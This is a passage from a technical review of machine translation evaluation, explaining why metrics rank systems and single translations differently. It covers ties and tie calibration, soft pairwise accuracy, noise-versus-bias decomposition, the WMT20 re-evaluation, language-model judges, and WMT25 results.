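| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| chrF | 21 | 22 | 8 |

The source-only sentinel ranked above COMET in the pooled correlation without receiving a translation. It could do this because some sources are harder to translate than others. Long sentences, for instance, tend to have more errors in translation, so a program that gives long sources low scores will agree with human judgements to some extent. The pooled and within-system correlations compare translations of different sources, so scoring this way raises both. It does not raise the within-source correlation, because the sentinel gives every translation of a source the same score.

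The source-only sentinel is also an extreme case of disagreement between the levels. All the systems translated the same sources, so it gives them the same average score and can't rank them. The metric in the earlier example with three systems and three sources has the opposite problem.

Perrella and colleagues suspect that trained metrics use the same cues. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the source-only sentinel's scores, but only 0.65 with the human scores. XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although annotators had judged many of these perfect or nearly perfect. The correlation with the sentinel is the weaker evidence of the two, since both metrics were trained in the same way on largely the same ratings, which could itself make their scores similar.

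GEMBA-MQM, by contrast, uses a language model not trained specifically on these ratings. That may be why it rises from seventh in the pooled ranking to joint first in the within-source ranking.

Grouping also helps to explain why the metric prismSrc had a moderate segment-level correlation but a negative system-level one at WMT 2023. The segment-level correlation was pooled across sources. When it was computed within each source instead, prismSrc fell to the second-lowest of the 14 ranks, so it was bad at comparing systems' translations at either level.

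Perrella and colleagues recommend the within-source correlation for this reason, but they acknowledge that only the pooled correlation tests whether a metric can separate good translations from bad ones regardless of source and system. Someone deciding which translations to publish needs a metric that can do this, and may find the difficulty of the source useful information.

### Ties and tie calibration

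Comparing translations of the same source creates another problem, because people often give them the same score. In the English–German data from WMT 2022, 53% of within-source pairs had tied MQM scores, usually because neither translation contained an error. Metrics also differ in how often they produce ties. Metric-X, which was trained to predict a score with many decimal places, tied 0.7% of the pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts the language model GPT-4 for a score, tied 69.6%, because its scores were mostly a few round numbers.

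The usual versions of Kendall's τ give no credit for a correctly predicted tie. Deutsch and colleagues, in *Ties Matter*, illustrate the problem with six translations:

| | Scores | Kendall as WMT computed it in 2013 | Kendall as WMT computed it in 2021–22 | Pairs right, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 14 of 15 |
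| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 9 of 15 |

Metric 1 makes one mistake, reversing the last two translations. Metric 2 makes six, because it gives four different scores to the four translations that people scored equally. The 2013 version ignored every tie, so it gave Metric 2 a perfect score. The 2021–22 version gave the two metrics almost the same score.

From 2017 to 2020, WMT excluded pairs of translations that people had scored equally, but counted a tie in the metric's scores as an error. This rule heavily penalised metrics with few distinct scores. MaTESe, which marks errors and computes a score from them, would have had a τ of −0.459 under this rule on the English–German data. Breaking its ties at random would have raised that to about 0.15 without adding any information about the translations.

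Ties can also remove difficult sources from the calculation. If a metric gives every system the same score on a source, the correlation for that source is undefined, and in practice researchers leave it out of the average. A metric could therefore improve its result by giving tied scores wherever its predictions are uncertain. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few broad bands, which raised its within-source correlation considerably. The problem was already present in WMT's 2022 comparison, where MaTESe's correlation of 0.281 covered 773 sources and Metric-X's 0.270 covered 1,133. On those 773 sources, Metric-X's correlation was higher than MaTESe's, at 0.296.

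Their remedy is to count tied pairs like any others:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + pairs correctly tied) / all pairs

This would be unfair to metrics such as Metric-X, which almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Tie calibration corrects for that by treating two translations as tied if their metric scores differ by no more than a threshold, ε. It tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. For Metric 2 above, a threshold of 1 correctly turns three pairs into ties, but it also ties two pairs that the metric had ordered correctly. Its accuracy rises from 9 to 10 pairs out of 15, still well below Metric 1's.

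Grouping and the treatment of ties together change the winner on the English–German data. Each cell below gives the result and, in brackets, the metric's rank among the 18 tested:

| | Pooled, 2021–22 Kendall | Within source, 2021–22 Kendall | Within source, 2017–20 Kendall | Within source, calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.361 (1) | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.594 (3) |
| Metric-X | 0.356 (2) | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
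| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.347 (4) | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| MaTESe | 0.323 (6) | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |

Calibrated accuracy tests every metric on the same pairs, but its values are easy to misread. A dummy metric that calls every pair a tie scores 0.534, because people tied 53.4% of the pairs. Metric-X, the best of the real metrics, scores only seven percentage points higher. Someone who took 0.5 as the score for guessing would overestimate all of these metrics.

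Perrella and colleagues object that calibration now favours metrics with finely graded scores, because it can give them almost any number of ties but can't remove the ties that GEMBA-MQM already has. To show this, they added random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores, which broke ties at random but was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores. When people tied few pairs, the noisy version did significantly better than the original. With no human ties, it would have ranked second and the original second to last.

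They recommend against choosing the threshold on the test set, but choosing it on separate data would not make the comparison fair either. When the share of human ties in the separate data differed from the share in the test set, the finely graded metrics lost their advantage and could even be at a disadvantage. The share varies a lot in practice. In WMT's Chinese–English data it rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022, and Deutsch and colleagues found that a threshold from one year did not suit the other.

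### Pairwise accuracy and soft pairwise accuracy

Ties are rare between whole systems, so system-level pairwise accuracy is simpler. For each pair of systems, one checks whether the metric's averages are in the same order as the human averages, and then divides the number of matches by the number of pairs. Without ties, this is Kendall's τ on another scale:

pairwise accuracy = (τ + 1) / 2

The weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it gives every pair of systems the same weight. If people rate two systems almost equally, their order may be due to chance, but a metric that reverses it is penalised as much as one that ranks a terrible system above an excellent one. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes account of the statistical confidence with which the metric and the human ratings rank each pair.

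To calculate it, one first takes two systems' human scores on the same sources and finds the difference between their averages. A permutation test then swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen sources and recalculates the difference, many times over. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real one. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that the second is, and 0.5 means there is nothing to choose between them. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value. SPA is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

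SPA = 1 − average of |p(human) − p(metric)| over all pairs

Three invented pairs show how this differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy:

| Pair | p (human) | p (metric) | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| C and D | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| E and F | 0.04 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The metric reverses C and D, but human raters could hardly separate them, so SPA barely penalises it. It orders E and F correctly, but by a margin that could easily be chance, and gets little more than half credit. A metric with a p-value of 0.5 for every pair would score at least 0.5, so an SPA of 0.6 is poor.

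SPA became WMT's official system-level measure in 2024. It reduces the influence of chance but can't correct system bias. As the test set grows, the p-values from the metric and from the human judgements both approach 0 or 1, even for pairs that a biased metric ranks wrongly, and SPA approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy.

### Systems that differ in adequacy or in fluency

Pairwise measures also leave open which qualities the metric has to recognise. An MQM score adds together the penalties for adequacy errors and fluency errors. Suppose three systems have the following averages:

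| | Adequacy | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| System B | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| System C | −10 | −1 | −11 |

A metric that measured only adequacy would order all three pairs correctly, and one that measured only fluency would get all three wrong, because the systems differ much more in adequacy than in fluency. If they differed much more in fluency instead, the fluency metric would order the pairs better. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) reports that WMT's data have mostly favoured adequacy because of the systems they include.

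Shayegh and Kazemi measure this balance with a number they call β:

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

Both variances are across systems. In the example their ratio is 16 to 1, so β is 0.94. Shayegh and Kazemi change β without inventing systems by giving some real systems more weight in SPA than others, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. They tested the method on 11 sets of WMT data by adding known amounts of adequacy or fluency information to real metrics. As β increased, SPA increasingly ranked the versions that leaned towards adequacy higher.

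The balance can change which metric looks best. On the Chinese–English data from 2023, several versions of MetricX and XCOMET changed places as β varied, even though the weights stayed nearly equal. On the English–German data from 2024, their order hardly changed. Shayegh and Kazemi picked these two datasets to show both outcomes, so we can't infer from them which is more common. There is also no correct β, since nobody knows how translation systems in general are distributed, and users with different needs, such as a publisher of novels and a publisher of safety manuals, might reasonably want different values.

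Fomicheva and Specia found that the metrics that agreed best with human judgements of adequacy usually agreed best with judgements of fluency too. But they studied single sentences and an older generation of metrics.

The balance between adequacy and fluency could also make the two levels disagree. One system's sentences may differ mainly in adequacy, because only some contain a serious mistranslation, while the averages of several good systems may differ mainly in fluency. An adequacy metric would then do well at the sentence level and badly at the system level. This is a conjecture, because Shayegh and Kazemi studied only the system level.

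### What these repairs leave unexplained

Removing outliers narrows the gap between system-level and sentence-level correlations by lowering inflated system-level ones. But comparing only translations of the same source can widen the gap, because it lowers the sentence-level correlations of many trained metrics. COMET-22's τ on the English–German data, for instance, falls from 0.361 to 0.258.

The choice of systems also has effects that nobody has fully explained. When Shayegh and Kazemi left out systems at random, the ranking of metrics changed, and the balance between adequacy and fluency was not the main reason.

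It is hard to know whether a repair to a correlation measure has worked, because researchers have no agreed ranking of metrics to check it against. Deutsch and colleagues know of no way to prove that their accuracy measure is fairer than Kendall's τ. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares sentence-level measures partly by whether they rank sentinel metrics near the bottom. This can expose a bad measure, but two measures that both rank the sentinels low may still rank the real metrics differently.

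Noise and system bias would make the levels disagree even if researchers used the same statistic for both. The variance model has no outliers, ties or easy sources. If different systems' errors on the same source are unrelated, the two metrics from the previous section would put the following shares of pairs in the right order, with 1,000 sentences per system:

| | Unbiased metric, c = 4 | Biased metric, c = 16 |
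|---|---|---|
| Two translations of the same source | 56% | 73% |
| Two systems | 94% | 75% |

The biased metric is still clearly better on single translations and clearly worse on systems. In a real case at WMT 2023, XCOMET rated NLLB-Greedy too highly, an error that a better statistic can't remove.

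## How much of a metric's error is noise and how much is bias?

A longer test set averages out the noise in a metric's scores but does not remove the bias. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured both for the metrics of the time. They treat metrics and human raters as two ways of estimating the average score a system would get if people rated infinitely many of its outputs. Human averages are unbiased, meaning that they would be right with enough ratings, but they vary a lot between samples. Metric averages vary little but can converge to the wrong value.

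### Splitting the error on a pair of systems

Wei and Jia count how often a metric puts two systems in the wrong order. They can only check the metric against observed human averages, which may themselves be in the wrong order. Each pair of systems therefore has three properties:

- Label noise is the probability that a fresh sample of human ratings would put the pair in the wrong order.
- Bias is 1 if the metric would put the pair in the wrong order on an unlimited test set, and 0 if it would not.
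- Variance is the probability that the metric's order on a finite test set differs from its order on an unlimited one.

The observed error, which is the probability that the metric and the human ratings disagree about the pair, is then:

observed error = a × noise + bias ± variance

The variance is added if the metric's long-run order is right, because chance can only introduce errors, and subtracted if that order is wrong, because chance sometimes corrects it. The factor a is twice the probability that the metric is right, minus 1, so label noise has no effect on a metric that is right half the time.

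Suppose that human ratings would reverse a certain pair 10% of the time, and that a metric departs from its long-run order 20% of the time:

| Metric's long-run order | a × noise | Bias | Variance | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.06 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.26 |
| Wrong | −0.06 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.74 |

Nobody can repeat WMT thousands of times to measure these probabilities, so Wei and Jia used the bootstrap. They drew 10,000 samples from the existing data, with replacement, and worked out the order of each pair in every sample. They treated the most common human order as the true one and the most common metric order as the metric's long-run order. They then estimated the noise as the share of samples in which the human order differs from the true one, and the variance as the share in which the metric's order differs from its long-run order.

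### What averaging left behind

The translation data covered 261 systems that translated into English at WMT from 2016 to 2019. They form 1,324 pairs of systems from the same year and language pair. Each system had between 1,312 and 5,612 human judgements on a 0–100 scale. The summarisation data came from SummEval and covered 17 systems, which form 136 pairs. Each system had 100 summaries, each judged by three experts.

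| Metric | Texts | Observed error | From label noise | Bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Translations | 0.102 | 0.003 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| chrF | Translations | 0.124 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| BLEURT (2019 only) | Translations | 0.128 | 0.005 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| BLEU | Translations | 0.141 | 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| TER | Translations | 0.184 | 0.002 | 0.173 | 0.009 |
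| ROUGE | Summaries | 0.296 | −0.006 | 0.294 | 0.008 |
| METEOR | Summaries | 0.296 | 0.004 | 0.287 | 0.005 |
| BERTScore | Summaries | 0.330 | −0.004 | 0.338 | −0.004 |

Bias makes up 90% of BLEU's error on translations and nearly all of ROUGE's on summaries. BLEU's designers were right that errors on individual sentences average out, since the limited size of the test sets added only 0.007 to BLEU's error. But even with unlimited test sets and noise-free human scores, BLEU would have put about one pair of systems in eight in the wrong order.

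Label noise also had a small effect, adding at most 0.010 to the error of any real metric. By comparison, a metric that always gave the true order would have had an observed error of 0.047 on the translations, because the human order would sometimes be wrong. The effect on real metrics was smaller because the pairs that people found hard to order were mostly pairs on which the metrics' order was also uncertain, where the factor a is close to zero.

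The variance column is a net figure, so it makes the metrics look steadier than they were. Deutsch, Dror and Roth's correlations between rankings from different samples of 100 articles imply that 10% to 20% of pairs changed order from one sample to the next. ROUGE's variance figure is only 0.008 probably because lucky and unlucky reversals nearly cancelled out, not because its rankings were stable.

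### What "bias" means here

Bootstrap samples can't reveal the true order of two systems. Their averages centre on the average of the original ratings, so the order treated as true is nearly always the order of the original human averages. Likewise, the metric's long-run order is nearly always its order on the original test set. The bias component is therefore close to the share of system pairs on which the metric and people originally disagreed, and any chance error in the original data is counted as bias.

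Bad luck probably explains only a small part of it. Resampling adds a second round of chance to data that already contain one, and the second round raised BLEU's error by 0.014, from 0.127 to 0.141. If the first round did about as much, BLEU's real bias was about 0.11, still four-fifths of its observed error. By the same reasoning BERTScore's was about 0.07. The summarisation figures are much less certain, because 17 systems are few. (An appendix to the paper also gives ROUGE's error as 0.221 under conditions where it should be 0.294, without explaining the difference.)

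Bias here means ranking systems in the wrong order, regardless of how strongly the metric favours one of them. If a metric over-rates a system by two points and the nearest other systems are three points away, no pair is reversed and the bias is zero. A preference of a tenth of a point counts as a full error if it reverses two nearly equal systems. Measures such as SysDep are meant to capture the size of the preference. The figures in the table also depend on how close the tested systems were, so BLEU's 0.127 could change with a different set of systems.

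### When a metric beats human raters

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. At WMT 2019, single human judgements had a standard deviation of 28.8 points. Wei and Jia split this into disagreement about the same output (21.4 points) and real differences in quality between outputs (19.3 points). The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total.

They then imagined a perfect annotator, who gives every output the score that people would give it on average. This annotator's system averages would still vary, because some sentences are better than others and a sample may happen to contain more of the good ones. One judgement from the perfect annotator is worth 2.24 ordinary ones (28.8² / 19.3²).

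Across the translation data, BERTScore was as accurate as human averages based on 600 judgements per system, or 300 from the perfect annotator. It would have ranked the systems better than human averages based on fewer judgements. This is an extreme case of disagreement between the sentence and system levels, because no metric can beat the perfect annotator on a single sentence, yet BERTScore on a large test set ranks systems more accurately than the perfect annotator does after 200 sentences.

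We can also use the break-even point to roughly estimate BERTScore's bias. If the biases are normally distributed, a metric and a group of raters are equally accurate when the metric's typical bias equals the standard error of the human averages. With 600 judgements, this standard error is 28.8 / √600, or about 1.2 points on the 100-point scale.

On summaries, no metric came close to the experts, regardless of the number of judgements. The experts disagreed little with one another, so human noise gave the metrics less of an advantage. The metrics' biases were also much larger.

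Wei and Jia's other case for metrics is a small difference between systems. To detect a true difference d between two systems, when single judgements have a standard deviation of s, each system needs about 26 × (s/d)² judgements. This gives a 95% chance of a significant result at the 5% level:

| True difference (points out of 100) | Perfect annotator | Ordinary raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,700 | 22,000 |
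| 2 | 2,400 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 390 | 860 |

These figures use the standard deviations from 2019. Wei and Jia considered several values and estimated that detecting a one-point difference takes 10,000 or more judgements from the perfect annotator. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT 2019 were within three points of one another. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, likewise found that human rating studies are usually too small to detect small differences between models.

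Wei and Jia describe the requirement as giving the right order 90% of the time, but it is stricter because the result must also be significant. Without that condition, about 1,200 judgements from the perfect annotator, or 2,700 ordinary ones, are enough to order systems one point apart correctly 90% of the time. WMT's larger samples were therefore more useful for close systems than the table suggests.

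Metric scores reach significance more easily than human scores. The difference in BERTScore was significant for more than half of the pairs whose human scores did not differ significantly. But a significant difference between metric scores only shows that the metric would probably put the two systems in the same order again, and that order may be wrong. With a typical bias of 1.2 points per system, BERTScore would correctly order about 73% of pairs that are one point apart and 62% of pairs that are half a point apart. Human raters would do equally well with 600 judgements per system, and better with more.

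A small difference between two systems therefore doesn't by itself favour the metric over human judgements. The metric has an advantage only if the human sample is small, or if the metric's biases towards the two systems are similar, as they may be for two versions of the same system. Otherwise it can fail as badly as ROUGE-1 did on closely matched summarisers. Metric noise also matters again when systems are close. Card and colleagues estimate that a test set of 2,000 sentences gives only about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of one BLEU point.

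### The WMT 2020 re-evaluation

In *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, the organisers Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) checked whether the metrics or the human scores were at fault when the two disagreed. They looked for pairs of systems that every metric ordered differently from the human raters, and for German–English they found OPPO and Tohoku. They hired ten professional linguists to score the pair again. For English–German, the linguists also scored the top two systems, which were again OPPO and Tohoku, and a human translation. In the table, the figure in brackets is the score standardised for each rater's strictness, which WMT used for its official ranking.

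| | OPPO | Tohoku | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, WMT's raters | 84.6 (0.220) | 81.5 (0.179) | |
| German–English, linguists | 81.0 (−0.005) | 81.7 (0.010) | |
| English–German, WMT's raters | 87.4 (0.495) | 88.6 (0.468) | 85.1 (0.379) |
| English–German, linguists | 73.7 (−0.051) | 74.7 (−0.037) | 84.1 (0.088) |

The linguists ranked Tohoku above OPPO both times, as the metrics had. Mathur and colleagues concluded that metrics can help identify bad human ratings, and Wei and Jia offer their statistics as an explanation of the episode.

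The second round is weak evidence about OPPO and Tohoku. The linguists' margins were 0.7 and 1.0 points, and Mathur and colleagues report no significance test for them. For English–German, WMT's own raters had already given Tohoku the higher raw score, and OPPO led only on standardised scores. The second round also changed the raters as well as the sample, with professionals replacing a mixture of crowd workers and researchers. For German–English, the professionals compared the translations with the source text, whereas WMT's raters had compared them with a reference.

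Noise alone could explain the German–English reversal. WMT had roughly 650 ratings per system, which gives the difference between two standardised averages a standard error of about 0.055. OPPO's official lead was only 0.041. The organisers picked the pair because people and metrics disagreed about it, and a wrong human order is most likely to turn up in such cases, so the reversal doesn't show how often metrics are right in general.

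Two other evaluations support the metrics' order. In *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation*, Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues (2020) tested the German–English systems on about 5,500 items covering 107 linguistic phenomena. Tohoku was one of two systems that were significantly more accurate than the rest. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in English–German translations with MQM. Tohoku averaged 2.02 penalty points per segment, fewer than OPPO's 2.25.

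The human translation is a clearer case, and the metrics were wrong about it. The linguists scored it more than nine points above both systems, but the metrics, using another human translation as the reference, gave it an average of 9.14, compared with 10.05 for OPPO and 10.09 for Tohoku. When Mathur and colleagues replaced that reference with one that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as possible, the human translation came first by a wide margin.

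### When the human average is itself biased

Wei and Jia's decomposition takes the average human score as the truth, so it counts any bias that raters share as the metric's error. Freitag and colleagues show how much this can matter. They re-annotated ten English–German and ten Chinese–English outputs from WMT 2020, including human translations, with three professional annotators per segment. Most metrics agreed with the new ranking better than WMT's own human scores did.

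| Average system-level Kendall correlation of the metrics | With WMT's human scores | With MQM |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, machine systems | 0.436 | 0.637 |
| Chinese–English, machine systems | 0.309 | 0.443 |
| English–German, human translations included | 0.387 | 0.123 |
| Chinese–English, human translations included | 0.426 | 0.159 |

For the English–German machine systems, the metrics' average error falls from about 28% of pairs to 18%, though the metrics are the same. With only seven systems, the exact size of the drop means little, but the split between noise and bias clearly depends on who rates the translations.

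The error in WMT's scores was partly noise, because WMT had fewer than one usable rating per segment, and probably partly bias. WMT's raters ranked the heavily paraphrased German translation last of the ten outputs, while the professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. More ratings from the same people would not have corrected that preference. Wei and Jia acknowledge that their analysis assumes unbiased crowd workers, and that collecting human scores differently can change the ranking.

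The better human scores also revealed a bias in the metrics. Adding human translations lowered the metrics' correlation with MQM far more than their correlation with WMT's scores, because the professional raters scored those translations well above the machine translations and most metrics did not.

Professional annotation has sampling noise too. Freitag and colleagues estimate that an MQM ranking needs 951 ratings per English–German system, and 3,720 per Chinese–English system, to reach an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from all their data. Rating the same sentences for every system makes the comparison more accurate at no extra cost.

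### Trained metrics and language-model judges

BLEURT is the only metric in Wei and Jia's translation results that was trained on human ratings. Its bias of 0.108 was no better than chrF's, although the two were tested on different sets of pairs. The bias component is nearly the same as the share of pairs a metric puts in the wrong order, so that share allows a rough comparison with later trained metrics. It was 0.095 for XCOMET on the Chinese–English data that von Däniken and colleagues used. The systems and human scores were different from those of 2016–2019, so this doesn't show whether training has reduced the bias, but training has not removed it.

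*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) suggests that noise may still be a problem for trained reference-free metrics. Across nine systems, the average scores from these metrics covered only about 3% to 6% of each metric's scale, compared with 12% for the human scores, so small fluctuations could change the ranking. But a narrow range doesn't prove this, because halving all of a metric's scores would halve its range without changing any ranking. The gaps between systems have to be compared with the metric's own sampling error.

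Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, offer the closest counterpart for language-model judges. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers, and had five language models judge the same answers. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, they drew random samples of votes or verdicts and recorded the smallest size that gave the human order at least 95% of the time:

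| Number of pairs that needed | 25 | 50 | 100 | More than 100, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same result for both) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite were less noisy than human voters and nearly always agreed with them in the end. For the other three judges, more verdicts often did not help, which fits Wei and Jia's description of low variance and high bias. The comparison favours the human votes, because the correct order came from the full set of those votes. Some of the judges' failures may be near-ties that more than 100 verdicts would resolve.

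Han and Kim also measured the judges' preferences directly. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, GPT-6 Luna scored systems made by Anthropic 0.245 higher than the voters did. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its poor results.

### Removing the bias with a few human scores

In 2018 Chaganty and colleagues showed how to combine human scores for some of a system's outputs, which give a noisy estimate of its quality, with metric scores, which give a biased one. In its simplest form, the method averages the metric's scores over all of the system's outputs, then adds the average difference (human score minus metric score) on the outputs that people have rated. Adding this difference cancels the metric's bias on that system.

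The best-weighted version cuts the number of human judgements needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between metric and human scores within the system, provided the metric can score an unlimited number of outputs. A within-system correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the judgements. Even the perfect annotator's scores would save only 45% on the WMT 2019 data, because the raters' noise would remain. Sentence-level accuracy is therefore useful even to someone who only wants to compare systems.

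*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the evaluation of translation metrics. It does not model disagreement between raters separately, and its method may not apply directly to metrics such as corpus BLEU, whose system score is not an average over outputs. For answers that are either right or wrong, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate how often a language-model judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. It then uses these rates to correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set. With a good enough judge, the result varies less than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone.

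## Do the two levels still disagree for trained metrics and language-model judges?

Newer metrics still give different results at the two levels. At WMT 2025, language models were best at ranking systems, while older metrics that compare a translation with a reference were best on single segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 systems for each pair. It scored the metrics by soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) at the system level and by tie-calibrated accuracy among translations of the same source at the segment level.

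Twelve of the 48 metrics were general-purpose language models. Each received the source, the translation and a short prompt asking for a whole number from 0 to 100, but no reference. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references, with ranks in brackets. Metrics can share a rank.

| Metric | Type | By system | By segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
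| TASER-Ref | Prompted language model with reference | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted language model | 0.811 (3) | 0.533 (9) |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to reference | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | Similarity to reference | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| BERTScore | Similarity to reference | 0.770 (6) | 0.553 (3) |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained on human ratings | 0.727 (8) | 0.539 (7) |
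| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |

YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore but gives rarer words more weight. Trained metrics had outranked this kind of metric in recent years, and Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising. They suggest several possible causes. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult source texts. The segments were as long as paragraphs, so each language pair had fewer of them. The languages and translation quality also varied more than before.

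These changes could well have hurt trained metrics. COMET-22, for example, was trained on ratings that WMT collected when its segments were single sentences. But the changes don't explain why Claude 4 ranked second at the system level and 31st at the segment level. The choice of SPA doesn't explain it either, because ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same results.

### Whole-number scores and ties

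A likely reason the language models did poorly at the segment level is that they often gave the same score to several translations of the same source. Tie calibration can't separate equal scores.

This can matter a lot. On English–Czech, Claude 4 got 28% of the pairs right, while a program that assigned random scores with many decimal places would get about 47%. Calibration can treat every pair as a tie, so any metric can score at least the share of pairs that people tied. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.053 on English–Czech, so people tied at most 5.3% of the pairs. The random scores would almost never tie, so they would get about half of the other pairs right.

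Claude 4 also had the highest system-level score of any metric on English–Czech (0.880), so it is unlikely to have been worse than chance at recognising good translations. If it correctly ordered 65% of the pairs to which it gave different scores, it must have tied nearly 60% of all pairs to score 28% overall. By the same reasoning, random scores would average about 0.44 across all 14 language pairs, and 11 of the 12 language models did worse.

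Ties are much less of a problem for a metric at the system level. If a judge gives most acceptable translations 85 and most flawed ones 60, it can't rank two translations that both score 85, but a system with more acceptable translations will still have a higher average. This rounding adds noise that largely averages out over a few hundred segments.

Language pairs with many human ties support this explanation. For English–Korean, where people tied about 46% of pairs, GPT-4.1 had the highest segment-level score of all. For English–Maasai, with about 49% ties, Claude 4 came first and GPT-4.1 second. (The Maasai result may depend on the annotator. A second annotator tied about 67% of the pairs, and against those scores none of the teams' main submissions did better than calling every pair a tie.)

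The low segment-level scores still matter to someone choosing among candidate translations, since a judge that gives all five candidates 85 points doesn't help them pick one. But these scores mostly reflect how the organisers asked for the ratings. GEMBA-v2 uses GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than GPT-4.1, but did clearly better by segment (0.533 against 0.489).

### The effect of one Arabic dialect

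Ties can't explain why YiSi-1 and chrF beat trained metrics, because all of these give finely graded scores. Much of that lead came from a single language pair, English into Egyptian Arabic. Leaving it out and averaging the other 13 changes the order:

| Metric | All 14 language pairs | Without Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.555 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.549 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.544 |
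| TASER-Ref | 0.549 | 0.558 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | 0.539 | 0.552 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.544 |

Without Arabic, TASER-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, moves from fourth to first at the segment level, and the range from best to worst shrinks to 0.014. In that case, a language model that receives the reference is about as good as any other metric at the segment level and among the best at the system level.

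The Arabic data were unusual because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Annotators marked this down severely, and the organisers' figures imply that about three-fifths of the Arabic translations scored below 10 out of 100. A metric that compares wording with an Egyptian reference will penalise the wrong dialect, at least indirectly. COMETKiwi, a trained metric that uses no reference, had an SPA of 0.140 on this language pair, meaning it ranked most pairs of systems in the wrong order, with high statistical confidence.

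This is system bias in an extreme form, because a system that writes the wrong dialect usually does so throughout the test set.

### Tuned systems and poor references

Lavie and colleagues also measured the bias that arises when developers tune translation systems to a metric. They recalculated SPA using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

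| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22 was 0.082 behind YiSi-1 on all systems, but only 0.019 behind on the selected systems. About three-quarters of its disadvantage therefore came from the tuned systems. It was still well behind GPT-4.1, so tuning is only part of the reason the language models did better.

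The translation-only sentinel, which receives neither the source nor the reference, gained more than any real metric. Its gain suggests that tuning produced text that looked better than it was, although the smaller set of systems may also have been easier to rank.

References were another source of system-level error. In some language pairs, annotators rated the human reference above all the systems, while in others they placed it around the middle of the ranking. Averaging the organisers' results by language pair gives:

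| How people rated the reference | Language pairs | YiSi-1, by system | GPT-4.1, by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than every system | 5 | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| In between, or not classified | 6 | 0.777 | 0.840 |
| Around the middle of the systems | 3 | 0.700 | 0.838 |

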